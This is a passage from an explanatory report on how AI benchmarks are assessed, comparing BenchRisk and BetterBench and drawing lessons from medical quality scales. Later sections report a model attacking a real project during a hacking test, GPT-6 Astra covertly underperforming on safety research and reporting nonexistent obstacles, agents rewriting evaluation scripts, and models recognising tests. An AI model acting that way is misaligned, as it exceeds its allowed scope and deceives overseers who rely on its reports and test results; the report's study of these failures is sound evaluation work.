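P is the share of pairs of reviewers who agree, averaged over all the items. Five reviewers make ten pairs. All ten pairs agree on the 117 items where the reviewers were unanimous, six agree on the 33 items where one reviewer dissented, and four agree on the 46 items where two dissented. P is therefore (117 × 1 + 33 × 0.6 + 46 × 0.4) / 196, or 0.79. Pₑ is the share of pairs who would agree if every reviewer answered at random, giving each answer as often as the group did.

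The reported kappa is 0.53, which implies that chance agreement (Pₑ) was about 0.56. This kappa puts agreement about halfway between chance and perfect, which McGregor and colleagues call moderate. Most disagreements came from reviewers' mistakes or from questions that called for subjective judgement.

Reviewers who were new to BenchRisk would probably agree less. All five reviewers in the test had co-written the framework, and the team had already used BBQ to clarify the wording of its failure modes. The test also covered only one benchmark, so it can't show whether reviewers would rank several in the same order. The ranking can change if a reviewer is stricter with some benchmarks than with others, whereas equal strictness throughout only lowers the scores.

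The team also compared its answers with those of a BBQ author. The answers were fairly close on four of BenchRisk's five dimensions but further apart on intelligibility. The BBQ author wasn't necessarily right, because people who built a benchmark may be poor judges of how clear it is to a stranger. McGregor and colleagues conclude that the intelligibility criteria need more work.

### What BetterBench's consensus leaves unknown

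Each benchmark's reviewers scored it separately and then agreed on final scores, but Reuel and colleagues published only the final scores. A published 10 could come from two reviewers who both gave 10, or from two who gave 5 and 15 and settled on 10. Such a disagreement could matter, because ten points on one of the three maintenance criteria changes that stage's average by 3.3 points. Readers also can't tell whether reviewers settled their disagreements by following the better argument or by deferring to the more confident reviewer.

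Results from another review suggest that some of BetterBench's criteria are much easier to apply than others. In the review by Bean and colleagues, pairs of reviewers had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.94 on whether a benchmark was available but only 0.61 on whether the paper included a human baseline. BetterBench has similar criteria, and its reviewers choose among four levels, which leaves more room for disagreement than a yes or no.

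Reviewers can agree more closely when the questions are narrower and the rules stricter. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), two outside coders scored 11 benchmarks on eight dimensions. A pilot on two benchmarks had exposed ambiguities in the scoring guide, and the coders had to support every score above zero with a quotation and a page number. Their kappa was 0.85 across the 88 scores. It fell to 0.58 on whether a benchmark tests how models handle underspecified requests, because the coders found it hard to tell incidental clarification from clarification that the benchmark measured. The coders only had to decide what each benchmark scores, which is easier than deciding how well it does so.

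### MMLU and GPQA under two frameworks

BetterBench and BenchRisk both assessed MMLU, the broad academic exam, and GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions.

| Summary | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| BetterBench score (maximum 15) | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| BenchRisk mean (maximum 100) | 40 | 43 |
| BenchRisk minimum (maximum 100) | 11 | 5 |

BetterBench gives GPQA twice MMLU's score, but the two have nearly the same mean score on BenchRisk, and MMLU has the higher minimum score there. The BetterBench figures are probably usability scores, which leave out the design stage, because Reuel and colleagues call them weighted averages, their term for the usability score.

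GPQA and MMLU have nearly the same mean score on BenchRisk, but they differ widely on individual dimensions. GPQA leads by 34 points on correctness and 21 on intelligibility, while MMLU leads by 26 on consistency, 8 on comprehensiveness and 6 on longevity. Both benchmarks score lowest on longevity, and those scores are so low that MMLU's small lead is no reason to prefer it. Anyone worried about contamination has reason to be wary of both tests.

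The mismatch extends beyond these two benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two frameworks' scores on any dimension, which they attribute to the frameworks measuring different things. BetterBench does not assume that model developers may try to exploit a benchmark, that users may not read the documentation, or that somebody will rely on the score for a safety decision.

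This explanation works well for longevity, because BetterBench rewards openness that BenchRisk penalizes. It works less well for the other four dimensions. McGregor and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the needs of researchers and decision-makers diverge on longevity but align on those four. They also took 19 of their mitigations from BetterBench, and Anka Reuel is an author of both papers. Some relationship between the scores would therefore be unsurprising.

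The comparison may simply have been too small to detect one. The two published lists have only 14 benchmarks in common, if DecodingTrust counts once. With 14 data points, a correlation must reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant. Errors by reviewers make that harder, because they weaken any correlation between two sets of scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

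The data are compatible with a moderate relationship between BetterBench's design score and BenchRisk's correctness score, although the paper's caption describes the two as apparently independent, which is also possible. If the true correlation were 0.6 and each framework's scores had a reliability of 0.6, we would expect to observe a correlation of only 0.36. Even so, a reader can't use one framework's score to guess the other's.

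### Do the scores predict anything?

McGregor and colleagues tried once to check a BenchRisk score against later events, by comparing how quickly AI systems overtook humans on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, the only one of the seven with a high longevity score, but some other peculiarity of its puzzles could explain the slow progress.

A larger study casts some doubt on the idea behind the longevity score, which gives credit for keeping test data private. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close together to tell apart and are near the highest level anyone has reached. Their index is

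S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them. A value near 1 means the gap could easily be due to chance. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, with an index of at least 0.7.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and they advise developers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large benefit from secrecy. Even if none of those four had been among the 29, a standard exact test would give a p-value of about 0.11, which is not significant.

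Their finding that larger tests saturate less also needs care, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so gets a lower index for the same gap in scores. To reduce this effect, the team calculated the error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and its top and fifth-best models score 90% and 86%. Counting 100 questions gives an index of 0.47, while counting all 10,000 gives almost 0. When the team used the full number, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band out of five.

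Benchmarks with documented flaws, such as wrong answers or contamination, were more often saturated. They were also 21 months older on average, so age, rather than the flaws, may explain the difference.

Saturation is a poor test of longevity, because models may all score 98% after mastering the task, which Akhtar and colleagues regard as progress. A longevity score should predict whether the results remain trustworthy. Researchers could test that by writing new questions of the same kind every year and checking whether models do worse on them than on the originals.

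The predictive evidence for other checklists is no stronger, as BenchJack's success against MLE-bench, the top scorer on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, illustrates.

### Choosing the weights

The order of MMLU and GPQA also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. BenchRisk's mean weights all five equally. Someone comparing two very similar models might reasonably count consistency twice, since chance variation could decide which model scores higher. MMLU would then score 43.3 and GPQA 41.5, which reverses their order.

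BetterBench also weights its criteria equally. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria take more work or contribute more to quality than others, and that developers could raise a score by meeting only the easy ones. They reply that such a benchmark would still be better than one that met no criteria. That is true, but users are more likely to choose between a benchmark that met the easy criteria and one that met the hard ones. They also ask developers not to game the assessment, for example by updating the date of the last code check without checking the code.

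BenchRisk weights failure modes by severity. This is an improvement in principle, since losing the answer key matters more than an unclear chart. But the severities are subjective estimates, and the paper doesn't report how much the ranking would change under other plausible values.

*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) gives each benchmark a single score that combines how well it separates models, how much room for improvement remains, and how widely people have adopted it. The paper reports that these indicators overlap only partly and treats this as a strength, since each adds information. But because they are combined, two benchmarks with the same score can have quite different problems, and popularity can make up for a weakness in measurement.

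### Conflicts of interest and self-assessment

McGregor and colleagues use an asterisk to disclose that AILuminate, the benchmark they scored highest, shares an author with BenchRisk. BBQ and version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark also have an asterisk. They also say that the developers of three benchmarks entered their own scores, which BenchRisk authors then confirmed. These appear to be the same three benchmarks.

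Sean McGregor, BenchRisk's lead author, remains connected with MLCommons, which makes AILuminate. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* names him as one of three leaders of its work on agents. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists his institute, AVERI, among the organizations whose people have worked with the group behind AILuminate.

None of this shows that anyone inflated a score. Version 0.5 got a mean of only 41, about average for the 26 benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues warn that building the list one benchmark at a time may favour the benchmarks they studied first, because they spent more time on them and recorded more of their good practices. The scores fit that pattern, with the first five benchmarks averaging 55 and the other 21 averaging 37. Without AILuminate, the early ones still averaged 50. But the team may have started with better benchmarks.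 It also says it may have overlooked failures peculiar to the later ones, which would favour those instead.

It would help settle the matter if reviewers with no connection to MLCommons rescored AILuminate and a few of its rivals. McGregor and colleagues instead expect developers' own assessments to replace the outside scores. Developers can include unpublished precautions in those assessments.

Experience in medicine suggests that this will also raise scores for the wrong reasons. *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017) describes a survey of 104 researchers who had run double-blind trials. Asked directly, 43% said that their data analysts had not known which patients received which treatment, and 19% said the same of the people who wrote the paper. Of the published articles, 3% reported the first precaution and none reported the second. Higgins and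 colleagues consider the survey answers implausible. They recommend open questions, such as asking researchers to describe everything they did to keep people unaware of the treatment, whereas BenchRisk phrases its mitigations as yes-or-no questions.

Reuel and colleagues assessed BetterBench with its own checklist and published the result. They answered yes to 28 of the 40 items in that version and "not applicable" to the other 12. Some of the answers are generous. The yes answers for a build status (which shows whether code passes its tests), a software requirements file and contact details rest on promises to add them on publication. Another yes has no justification. The team marked a script to replicate their results as not applicable, although their explanation says that they would release the code later.

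The exercise was still useful because it shows that people can fill in the checklist and gives developers an example to follow, but it is weak evidence that BetterBench's scores are accurate. The checklist has no item on whether human reviewers agree with each other or whether scores predict later problems, so BetterBench could pass its own test without evidence of either.

### What medicine learned about quality scores

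Medical researchers faced the same choice decades ago. When they combine many clinical trials in one analysis, they want to give less weight to badly run trials. By 1995 they had at least 25 scales and nine checklists for judging trial quality, each with three to 57 items.

In 1999, Jüni and colleagues tested whether the choice of scale mattered. They took 17 trials that compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery, and used each of 25 scales to separate high-quality trials from low-quality ones. They calculated how well the newer form, low-molecular-weight heparin, prevented clots in each group.

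With six of the scales, the newer drug showed a significant advantage in the low-quality trials but not in the high-quality ones. With seven others, it showed a significant advantage only in the high-quality trials. The remaining 12 gave similar estimates for both groups. A doctor who trusted only the high-quality trials could therefore have found a significant advantage or none, depending on the scale. Across the 25 scales, the estimated reduction in clots in high-quality trials ranged from 10% to 37%.

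The total scores were not significantly associated with the trials' results, but one specific flaw was. Trials in which the people judging the outcome knew who had received which drug exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average (95% confidence interval 1% to 57%). Two other suspected flaws had no significant association. The interval is wide, and the results come from only 17 trials of one treatment.

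Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000), in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials*, objected that the comparison used outdated scales, including a 1991 version of their own that they had since changed. But *Evaluating the role of quality assessment of primary studies in systematic reviews*, a newer study of cancer trials, found the same kind of disagreement among several scales with published evidence of reliability and validity. In a review of head and neck cancer, the number of comparisons from high-quality trials ranged from 2 to 14, depending on the scale. Reviewers can evidently agree on how to apply each scale even when different scales give different results, so a better kappa for BenchRisk or BetterBench would not make the two frameworks agree with each other.

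Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, now discourages summary scores. In its handbook, Higgins and colleagues argue that the weights are hard to justify and that a total makes it harder for readers to see how a trial did on each criterion. They also object that many scales give credit for reporting a precaution, whether or not the researchers carried it out properly. Checklists that assess an AI benchmark's documentation have the same weakness.

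A scale can also leave out something essential. *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias* (2008) examined the instructions of 50 groups that prepare Cochrane reviews. Forty-one recommended judging each aspect of a trial separately, and all 41 included allocation concealment, which stops staff from knowing what treatment the next patient will get. Nine recommended a scale, and only two of those nine included allocation concealment.

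Cochrane began developing a replacement in 2005, according to *The Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials*. Reviewers using that tool rate each source of bias as low, high or unclear risk and write down their reasons. Cochrane's *Assessing risk of bias in included studies (C52-C60)* requires a newer tool of the same kind for randomized trials. Reviewers may still reach an overall judgement, but Cochrane's *Summary assessments of the risk of bias* requires them to decide which sources of bias matter most for the question at hand.

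Judging each flaw separately still leaves it uncertain which flaws matter. *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002) examined individual quality measures across many areas of medicine. According to *Quality of studies included*, the 2002 paper found no association between treatment effects and either double blinding or allocation concealment in 276 trials. Earlier research had linked poor concealment to exaggerated benefits. Higgins and colleagues explain that tools for assessing trials are hard to validate because nobody knows the true amount of bias in a trial.

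Benchmark researchers can often measure flaws directly by rechecking a sample of the answers, running an agent that does nothing, or trying to fool the grader. If they did this for fifty benchmarks that reviewers had already scored, they could find out which criteria are associated with fewer flaws and drop the rest.

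## Do checklists change how benchmarks are built?

Even a checklist with the right criteria helps only if developers use it, answer it accurately and build better benchmarks as a result. Some developers now complete checklists for their own benchmarks, and readers can check at least some of the answers, but evidence that checklists improve benchmarks is much harder to find.

### BankerToolBench's answers

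BankerToolBench tests whether AI agents can do the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a spreadsheet model of a merger. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (*BankerToolBench*, 2026) write that the benchmark satisfies all relevant criteria in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, the 43-item list by Zhu and colleagues. The paper's three-paragraph appendix on the checklist doesn't list the items judged relevant or explain how the benchmark meets each one, so readers have to look for the evidence in the rest of the paper.

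Some of that evidence is good. At least four bankers worked on each of the 100 tasks, and two final reviewers had to accept each task. The team also tested its grader, a language-model agent that opens the finished files and marks them against about 150 pass/fail criteria per task. Two bankers independently marked 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks, and a third person settled their disagreements. The grader matched the final marks 88.2% of the time.

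Measured against the settled marks, the two bankers scored 90.9% and 85.8%, and the grader's score falls between them. This comparison slightly favours the bankers, because their own marks helped to determine the settled ones. Lau and colleagues conclude that the grader is more consistent than a second human, but they compare its score with the 84.6% of criteria on which the bankers agreed with each other, not with the bankers' scores against the settled marks.

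The grader is more often too lenient than too strict. It passed 18.6% of the criteria that the bankers judged unmet, and 39.6% of the unmet criteria about following instructions. It wrongly failed only 6.7% of the criteria that were met. These rates imply that it passed about 61% of all the criteria, while the bankers passed about 57%. The overall score is therefore only a little too high, but the score for following instructions is much less reliable. A yes-or-no question about the grader's accuracy would hide that difference.

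The team also correctly notes that an agent that does nothing will score zero, because it produces no files. But every task comes with at least one Excel file, so an agent that returns those files unchanged would be a harder test.

It is less clear how well the benchmark keeps agents away from the answers. The team has published some of the bankers' own solutions and the marking criteria, which include many of the correct figures. The prompt tells agents not to search the internet, but the paper describes the test environment as an isolated sandbox without mentioning a block on internet access. BenchJack ignored a similar instruction when it attacked MLE-bench.

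The appendix lists one limitation, that grading this kind of work is partly subjective and the scores therefore only approximate how useful an agent would be to a bank. The team has also kept some tasks private to check later whether models have overfitted to the public ones.

### AGENT4SCI's answers

*Automating ML for Science* gives more specific answers about its benchmark, AGENT4SCI, in which agents have 12 hours to improve on the best published models for scientific problems. In a pilot study, the team gave an agent the original research code for 12 tasks and found severe cheating on five. The agent sometimes reported results for only a favourable part of the test data, and sometimes changed the evaluation script or wrote the answers into its code.

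The team then redesigned the test. The working agent can't see the test data, a second agent calculates the score, and a third reads the record of the run to look for cheating. A checklist should produce this kind of change, although the paper doesn't show that the checklist prompted it.

The third agent found no cheating in the main runs. To test whether it would have detected any, the team had three different models audit the five pilot runs known to contain cheating, and each model caught all five. With only five cases, the true detection rate could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. The cheating in the pilot runs was also fairly obvious, and the auditors' instructions describe the same kinds of cheating.

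A benchmark may have shortcuts even if no agent has been found using them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports that several agents did the work properly on AutoLab tasks that had a shortcut to a high score. The paper recommends a new audit whenever developers change the task software, the harness, the grader or the scoring rule. A completed checklist therefore describes one version of a benchmark and can go out of date with the next update.

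In its answers to the agent checklist, the AGENT4SCI team names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. It discloses another gap only in the checklist that the NeurIPS conference requires at the end of the same paper, where it answers no to the question about error bars because most of its results come from a single run. Under the agent checklist, it writes that it reports variation between runs, which it measured for one agent on six of the 20 benchmarks.

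That variation can be large. On PFDelta, a test about electricity grids, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published result by 64.4% in the main run but by only 29.4% in one of three repeats. If the team had used that repeat instead, Opus's average improvement would have been 8.7% rather than 10.4%, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9.6%. The team does warn readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

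Both papers contain enough detail for a reader to find weaknesses that the checklist answers leave out. But both teams chose to complete the checklist, and teams with more to hide may be less likely to do so.

### Should reviewers accept a developer's word?

BenchRisk's maintainers plan to let developers score their own benchmarks without giving evidence. McGregor and colleagues argue that a research paper is also a statement by the developers, so it is no better as evidence than a direct answer to BenchRisk's question. A direct answer can also cover events after publication. For example, developers would have to confirm that they hadn't since shared secret test data with a paying partner.

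This argument is good when it concerns facts that only the developers know, but weaker when a paper includes data or code. Readers can see from BankerToolBench's results that its grader is lenient about instructions, which they couldn't learn from a yes on a form. BenchRisk could accept unsupported statements about private matters and still ask for a link to the evidence for claims about something measurable, such as a grader's accuracy.

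### Describing a benchmark without judging it

Several teams have proposed standard descriptions of benchmarks that leave the judgement to the reader. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides a form for developers to complete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses software to collect most of the information, and *Auto-Benchmark Card* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the description.

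| Standard | What it records | How its creators tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Eval Factsheets | 27 questions on the benchmark's origin, subject, data, grading and reliability | They completed it for three well-known benchmarks |
| Evaluation Cards | 28 fields on the benchmark and its published results | They interviewed 12 people and applied it to 635 benchmarks |
| Auto-BenchmarkCard | Purpose, method, limitations and possible risks | They report no test results |

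In a factsheet, the team behind the invented refusal benchmark would report that it has 500 requests, all in English, and that the grader searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry". A BetterBench reviewer would turn the same facts into points. Developers and critics can agree more easily on a description than on a score, and a description doesn't require anyone to choose weights. But the reader of a factsheet has to know that a phrase search is a crude way to detect refusals.

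A completed factsheet can also be wrong or incomplete. The example factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, gives its size as 80 questions but describes its design as a continuous arena with periodic updates. That description sounds more like Chatbot Arena, which the factsheet lists as a similar benchmark. The factsheet for HumanEval, a programming test, gives no model scores in its field for baseline models. Bordes and colleagues completed these examples themselves, so their study doesn't show whether other developers would find the form easy to use or give consistent answers.

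Reuel, Chim and colleagues turned to software because few developers had adopted earlier forms that people had to fill in by hand. They chose which fields to include after reviewing 52 papers with 730 recommendations. Their website shows whether a result includes the settings needed to repeat it, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether results from different sources are comparable. It deliberately gives no grades or pass marks. Documentation does get a completeness score between 0 and 1, but this measures how much information is present, not the quality of the benchmark.

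Records for 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, such as the maximum length of a reply. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both developers and outsiders had reported results. The developers' records contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. Its developers may have documented more than that, because many of the fields come from automatically written cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. For the other 424, those fields would have been blank however good the original paper was.

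One field, which shows whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, relies entirely on developers to volunteer the information. It was blank for every entry, possibly just because the website was new and developers hadn't heard of it.

### What automatic cards can verify

IBM's software uses a language model to write a card from a benchmark's catalogue entry, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and its research paper. Another tool adds possible risks. The software then splits the card into short factual statements and searches the sources for evidence about each one. Each statement gets a score, where 1 means the sources support it, 0 means they contradict it, and about 0.5 means they don't settle the question. A person or a language model can correct low-scoring statements.

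This process may catch statements that the language model invented, but Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that it can't tell whether a card leaves out something important. In their example, a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish with a few questions about Portuguese, and a card that listed only Portuguese as its language would pass the check.

The software also can't correct a false statement that appears consistently in its sources, so a card could repeat a paper's false description of its grader and still get a high score.

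The case for automation is that people often leave forms incomplete or copy old answers. Hofmann and colleagues cite a study of model cards, the standard descriptions that accompany AI models. The study found that only 14% of the cards mentioned risks, and 96% of those that did were identical. Requiring every card to have a risk section could easily lead to more copying.

### Official guidance

NIST also published an initial public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* in January 2026. The draft guidance covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues still cited the January draft in June, but under the title of NIST's separate guidance on misuse.

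The guidance is voluntary, so its effect will depend on whether companies, government buyers and journals expect people to follow it. It may also affect how people run benchmarks more than how developers build them.

### Have conference checklists improved research?

No one appears to have run a controlled study of any benchmark checklist. The closest evidence is the revision of CVE-Bench, but that is a single case, and the people who revised it had helped write the checklist they used. Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement in benchmark code over time, but their data end in November 2024, before most of these checklists were available.

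Machine-learning conferences have used more general checklists for longer. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Pineau and colleagues report that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019, when the conference introduced a checklist. But that year NeurIPS also began encouraging authors to submit code and ran a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce its papers. Code sharing was already becoming more common too, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the checklist.

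The evidence from natural language processing has a similar weakness. In *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), Magnusson, Smith and Dodge analysed 10,405 checklist responses from conference submissions. They found signs that authors reported more information, such as model settings and summary statistics, after the checklist was introduced. But the later figures come from authors' own checklist answers, and earlier papers have none, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

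Submissions with more yes answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because careful authors write better papers and can truthfully answer yes more often. But authors who know about this pattern have a reason to answer yes when the truth is "partly". Still, many were willing to give an unflattering answer to at least one question, since only 46% said they would release their code.

### A randomized trial in animal research

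The strongest evidence comes from biology. ARRIVE is a checklist of what researchers should report about animal experiments, including how they assigned animals to groups and whether the people measuring the results knew which group each animal was in. Hair and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* to two groups. The journal asked authors in one group to complete the checklist and handled the other manuscripts as usual. Trained assessors then checked the accepted papers against the checklist.

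No paper in either group complied fully. Reporting clearly improved on only one part of the checklist, the description of how the animals were kept, including details such as temperature and lighting. Without the checklist, 52.1% of papers reported this properly, compared with 74.1% with it. Hair and colleagues concluded that asking for a completed checklist is not enough, and suggested stricter editorial policies or a focus on the most important items.

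This is a reason to doubt that a form filled out at submission will improve AI benchmarks much, but the comparison isn't exact. The trial tested a request that editors did not strictly enforce, and it measured what authors reported, not how well they ran their experiments. Benchmark developers can also repair a grader or rerun a model after submission, whereas biologists can't randomize their animals once an experiment is over.

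A conference could run a similar trial on benchmarks. The AGENT4SCI team screened 497 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks. If organizers asked half of a group that size to complete a checklist, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 12 percentage points in the share of benchmarks whose code runs without changes. This assumes a share of 39% without the checklist, which is what Chu and colleagues found for safety benchmarks. Independent testers would need to run the code without knowing which teams had received the checklist.

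The timing of the checklist may matter as much as its content. A team that first sees it on the day of submission can easily add a paragraph about limitations, but it is unlikely to recruit experts and rewrite 500 questions. AGENT4SCI's developers found the cheating in a pilot study, when they could still change the test.

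## Could these checks catch a safety evaluation that only looks rigorous?

A team that follows a checklist from the start can still build a safety test that misses a dangerous model. Suppose a well-funded group rebuilds the hypothetical refusal benchmark. Chemists, virologists and security specialists write 1,000 new requests that a chatbot should refuse. The group checks its grader against expert marks, reports margins of error, releases working code and pays an engineer to maintain it.

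### A benchmark that scores 14 out of 15

The table marks this benchmark on twelve of BetterBench's 46 criteria, using the usual scale of 0, 5, 10 and 15 points.

| Criterion | What the team did | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Developers define the tested concept | Defined it as refusing help that would make serious harm easier | 15 |
| They describe how the concept becomes a task | Explained why each kind of request is dangerous | 15 |
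| They involve experts in the field | Had specialists write every request | 15 |
| They address sensitivity to the input | Reworded a tenth of the requests | 10 |
| They validate automatic grading | Compared the grader with experts on 300 replies and reported 98% agreement | 15 |
| They explain how to interpret the score | Stated that it covers single requests in English | 15 |
| They provide working evaluation code | Released code that runs on a new computer | 15 |
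| They provide a script that replicates the results | Released one for every result | 15 |
| They report statistical significance | Gave a 95% interval for each score | 15 |
| They discuss limitations | Wrote a page on them | 15 |
| They maintain a feedback channel | Answered every report but have not fixed every problem | 10 |
| They name a contact person | Named the engineer | 15 |

The average is 14.2, far above the 10 that Reuel and colleagues consider reasonably good. The 24 real benchmarks they assessed averaged only 5.6 on reporting statistical significance.

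Suppose two models take the test. Model A refuses dangerous requests in whatever form they come. Model B refuses when someone asks outright in a single message, but helps when the same work arrives as a series of steps in a long task. Each model refuses 980 of the 1,000 requests, so each scores 98%, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. Everything in the paper is correct, and adding more requests of the same kind would not reveal the difference between the models.

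None of the twelve criteria requires comparing a model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour elsewhere. The paper states that it covers only single requests, and BetterBench gives full marks for disclosing this. A reader who saw only the "98%" might miss this limitation and trust Model B with long tasks.

### A model that gives the right answer and does the wrong thing

An incident in July 2026 makes Model B more plausible. During a hacking test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

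In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reconstructed the incident in simulation. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added facts suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

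With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16, it still attacked in every run the team observed. When the summary also contained a section ordering it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A benchmark made of questions would have recorded the correct answers but not the attacks. The researchers suggest that the model's training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of that training to test this.

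Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, it found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three of them. The team also ran every model with its safeguards against hacking switched off, so the attack rates don't describe the products that customers use.

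### Which method can find which failure

The table compares the four checking methods described so far on five ways a safety evaluation can mislead. The last column gives the evidence that would expose each failure most directly.

| Failure | Reading the documents | Inspecting code and test items | Trying to break the benchmark | Analysing scores | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
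| Faulty grader | Only if the team reports its errors | Yes | Yes, if it passes bad replies | Sometimes | Experts regrade a sample |
| Narrow coverage | Only if the paper states its scope | Partly | No | Rarely | Specialists test what the benchmark left out |
| Weak effort to draw out a capability | Partly | Partly | No | Rarely | Another team tries harder |
| Evaluation awareness | No | No | No | No | Behaviour when the model doesn't suspect a test |
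| Selective reporting | Rarely | No | No | Rarely | The unpublished results |

A faulty grader is the easiest of these to find, because anyone with the replies can grade some of them again. Reading about the grader is much less reliable. BetterBench gives full marks to the rebuilt benchmark, which reports that its grader agreed with experts on 98% of 300 replies, but a faulty grader could match that figure. If the models refused 98% of the requests, a random sample of 300 replies would include only about six that were not refusals, so a grader that called every reply a refusal would also agree with the experts 98% of the time. The team should have picked a sample with plenty of harmful replies and reported how many the grader missed.

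Narrow coverage is harder to find, because attacking the grader or analyzing scores is unlikely to reveal which requests are missing. Benchmarks often leave out long conversations. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes a warning from Anthropic's November 2026 advice on safety tests that a model may handle a first message well and "respond inappropriately by the fifth". The same advice recommends involving experts, checking graders against humans and reporting uncertainty. The rebuilt benchmark does all three, but it sends only one message per conversation.

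Weak effort by testers matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring only if the model had a real chance to succeed. If the testers allowed one attempt, a short time limit and no tools, a reviewer can find those settings in the paper or the code and object. But only another test can show what the model could have done with better tools and fifty attempts. Judging a model's ability is harder still when it performs below that ability despite the testers' best efforts.

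### When the model holds back

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers. Staff had seen it add unnecessary preliminary steps, abandon working solutions and report nonexistent obstacles. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that its monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

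OpenAI used pairs of programming tasks to confirm the problem. IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes the method. Both tasks in a pair used technically identical code, but OpenAI changed the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the work looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like capability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

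The gap was hard to explain from the model's written reasoning. After OpenAI removed the runs in which Astra openly refused, 5 percentage points of the original 6 remained. Removing the runs in which it wrote that it intended to conceal how little it was helping reduced the gap by only another 0.3 points, so a reviewer who searched the records for such statements would have missed nearly all of the gap. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run that contained even a passing ethical doubt.

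According to IT之家, OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities in order to influence decisions about its release, and it considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. OpenAI could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down. A faulty grader used in training may have contributed, because in some tests it scored quiet underperformance higher than either open refusal or full effort. OpenAI has not established that this grader caused the problem.

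The paired design worked because both versions of a task were equally difficult, so a difference in results had to come from the description. Someone with only the safety version would have seen a score of 10% and concluded that the tasks were hard, even if the documentation was perfect. A team that tests for dangerous abilities could borrow the method by presenting the same technical work once as a hazard test and once as an ordinary job. But if the model recognized both as tests, the results might not differ.

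### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits all four methods. Even if the benchmark's paper, code and grader are sound, it can be wrong to assume that the model will behave the same way after the test.

Models' awareness of being tested already complicates real assessments. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often in the UK institute's reconstruction, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all. After reading the records by hand, Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from Opus 5.5 being more aware that its alignment might be under test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the reconstruction because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute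 disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the newer models' behaviour.

A little arithmetic shows why a score can't settle that disagreement. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share h of the situations where it suspects nothing, and that it recognizes a share a of the tests and always behaves well in those. The test will then measure

measured rate = (1 − a) × h

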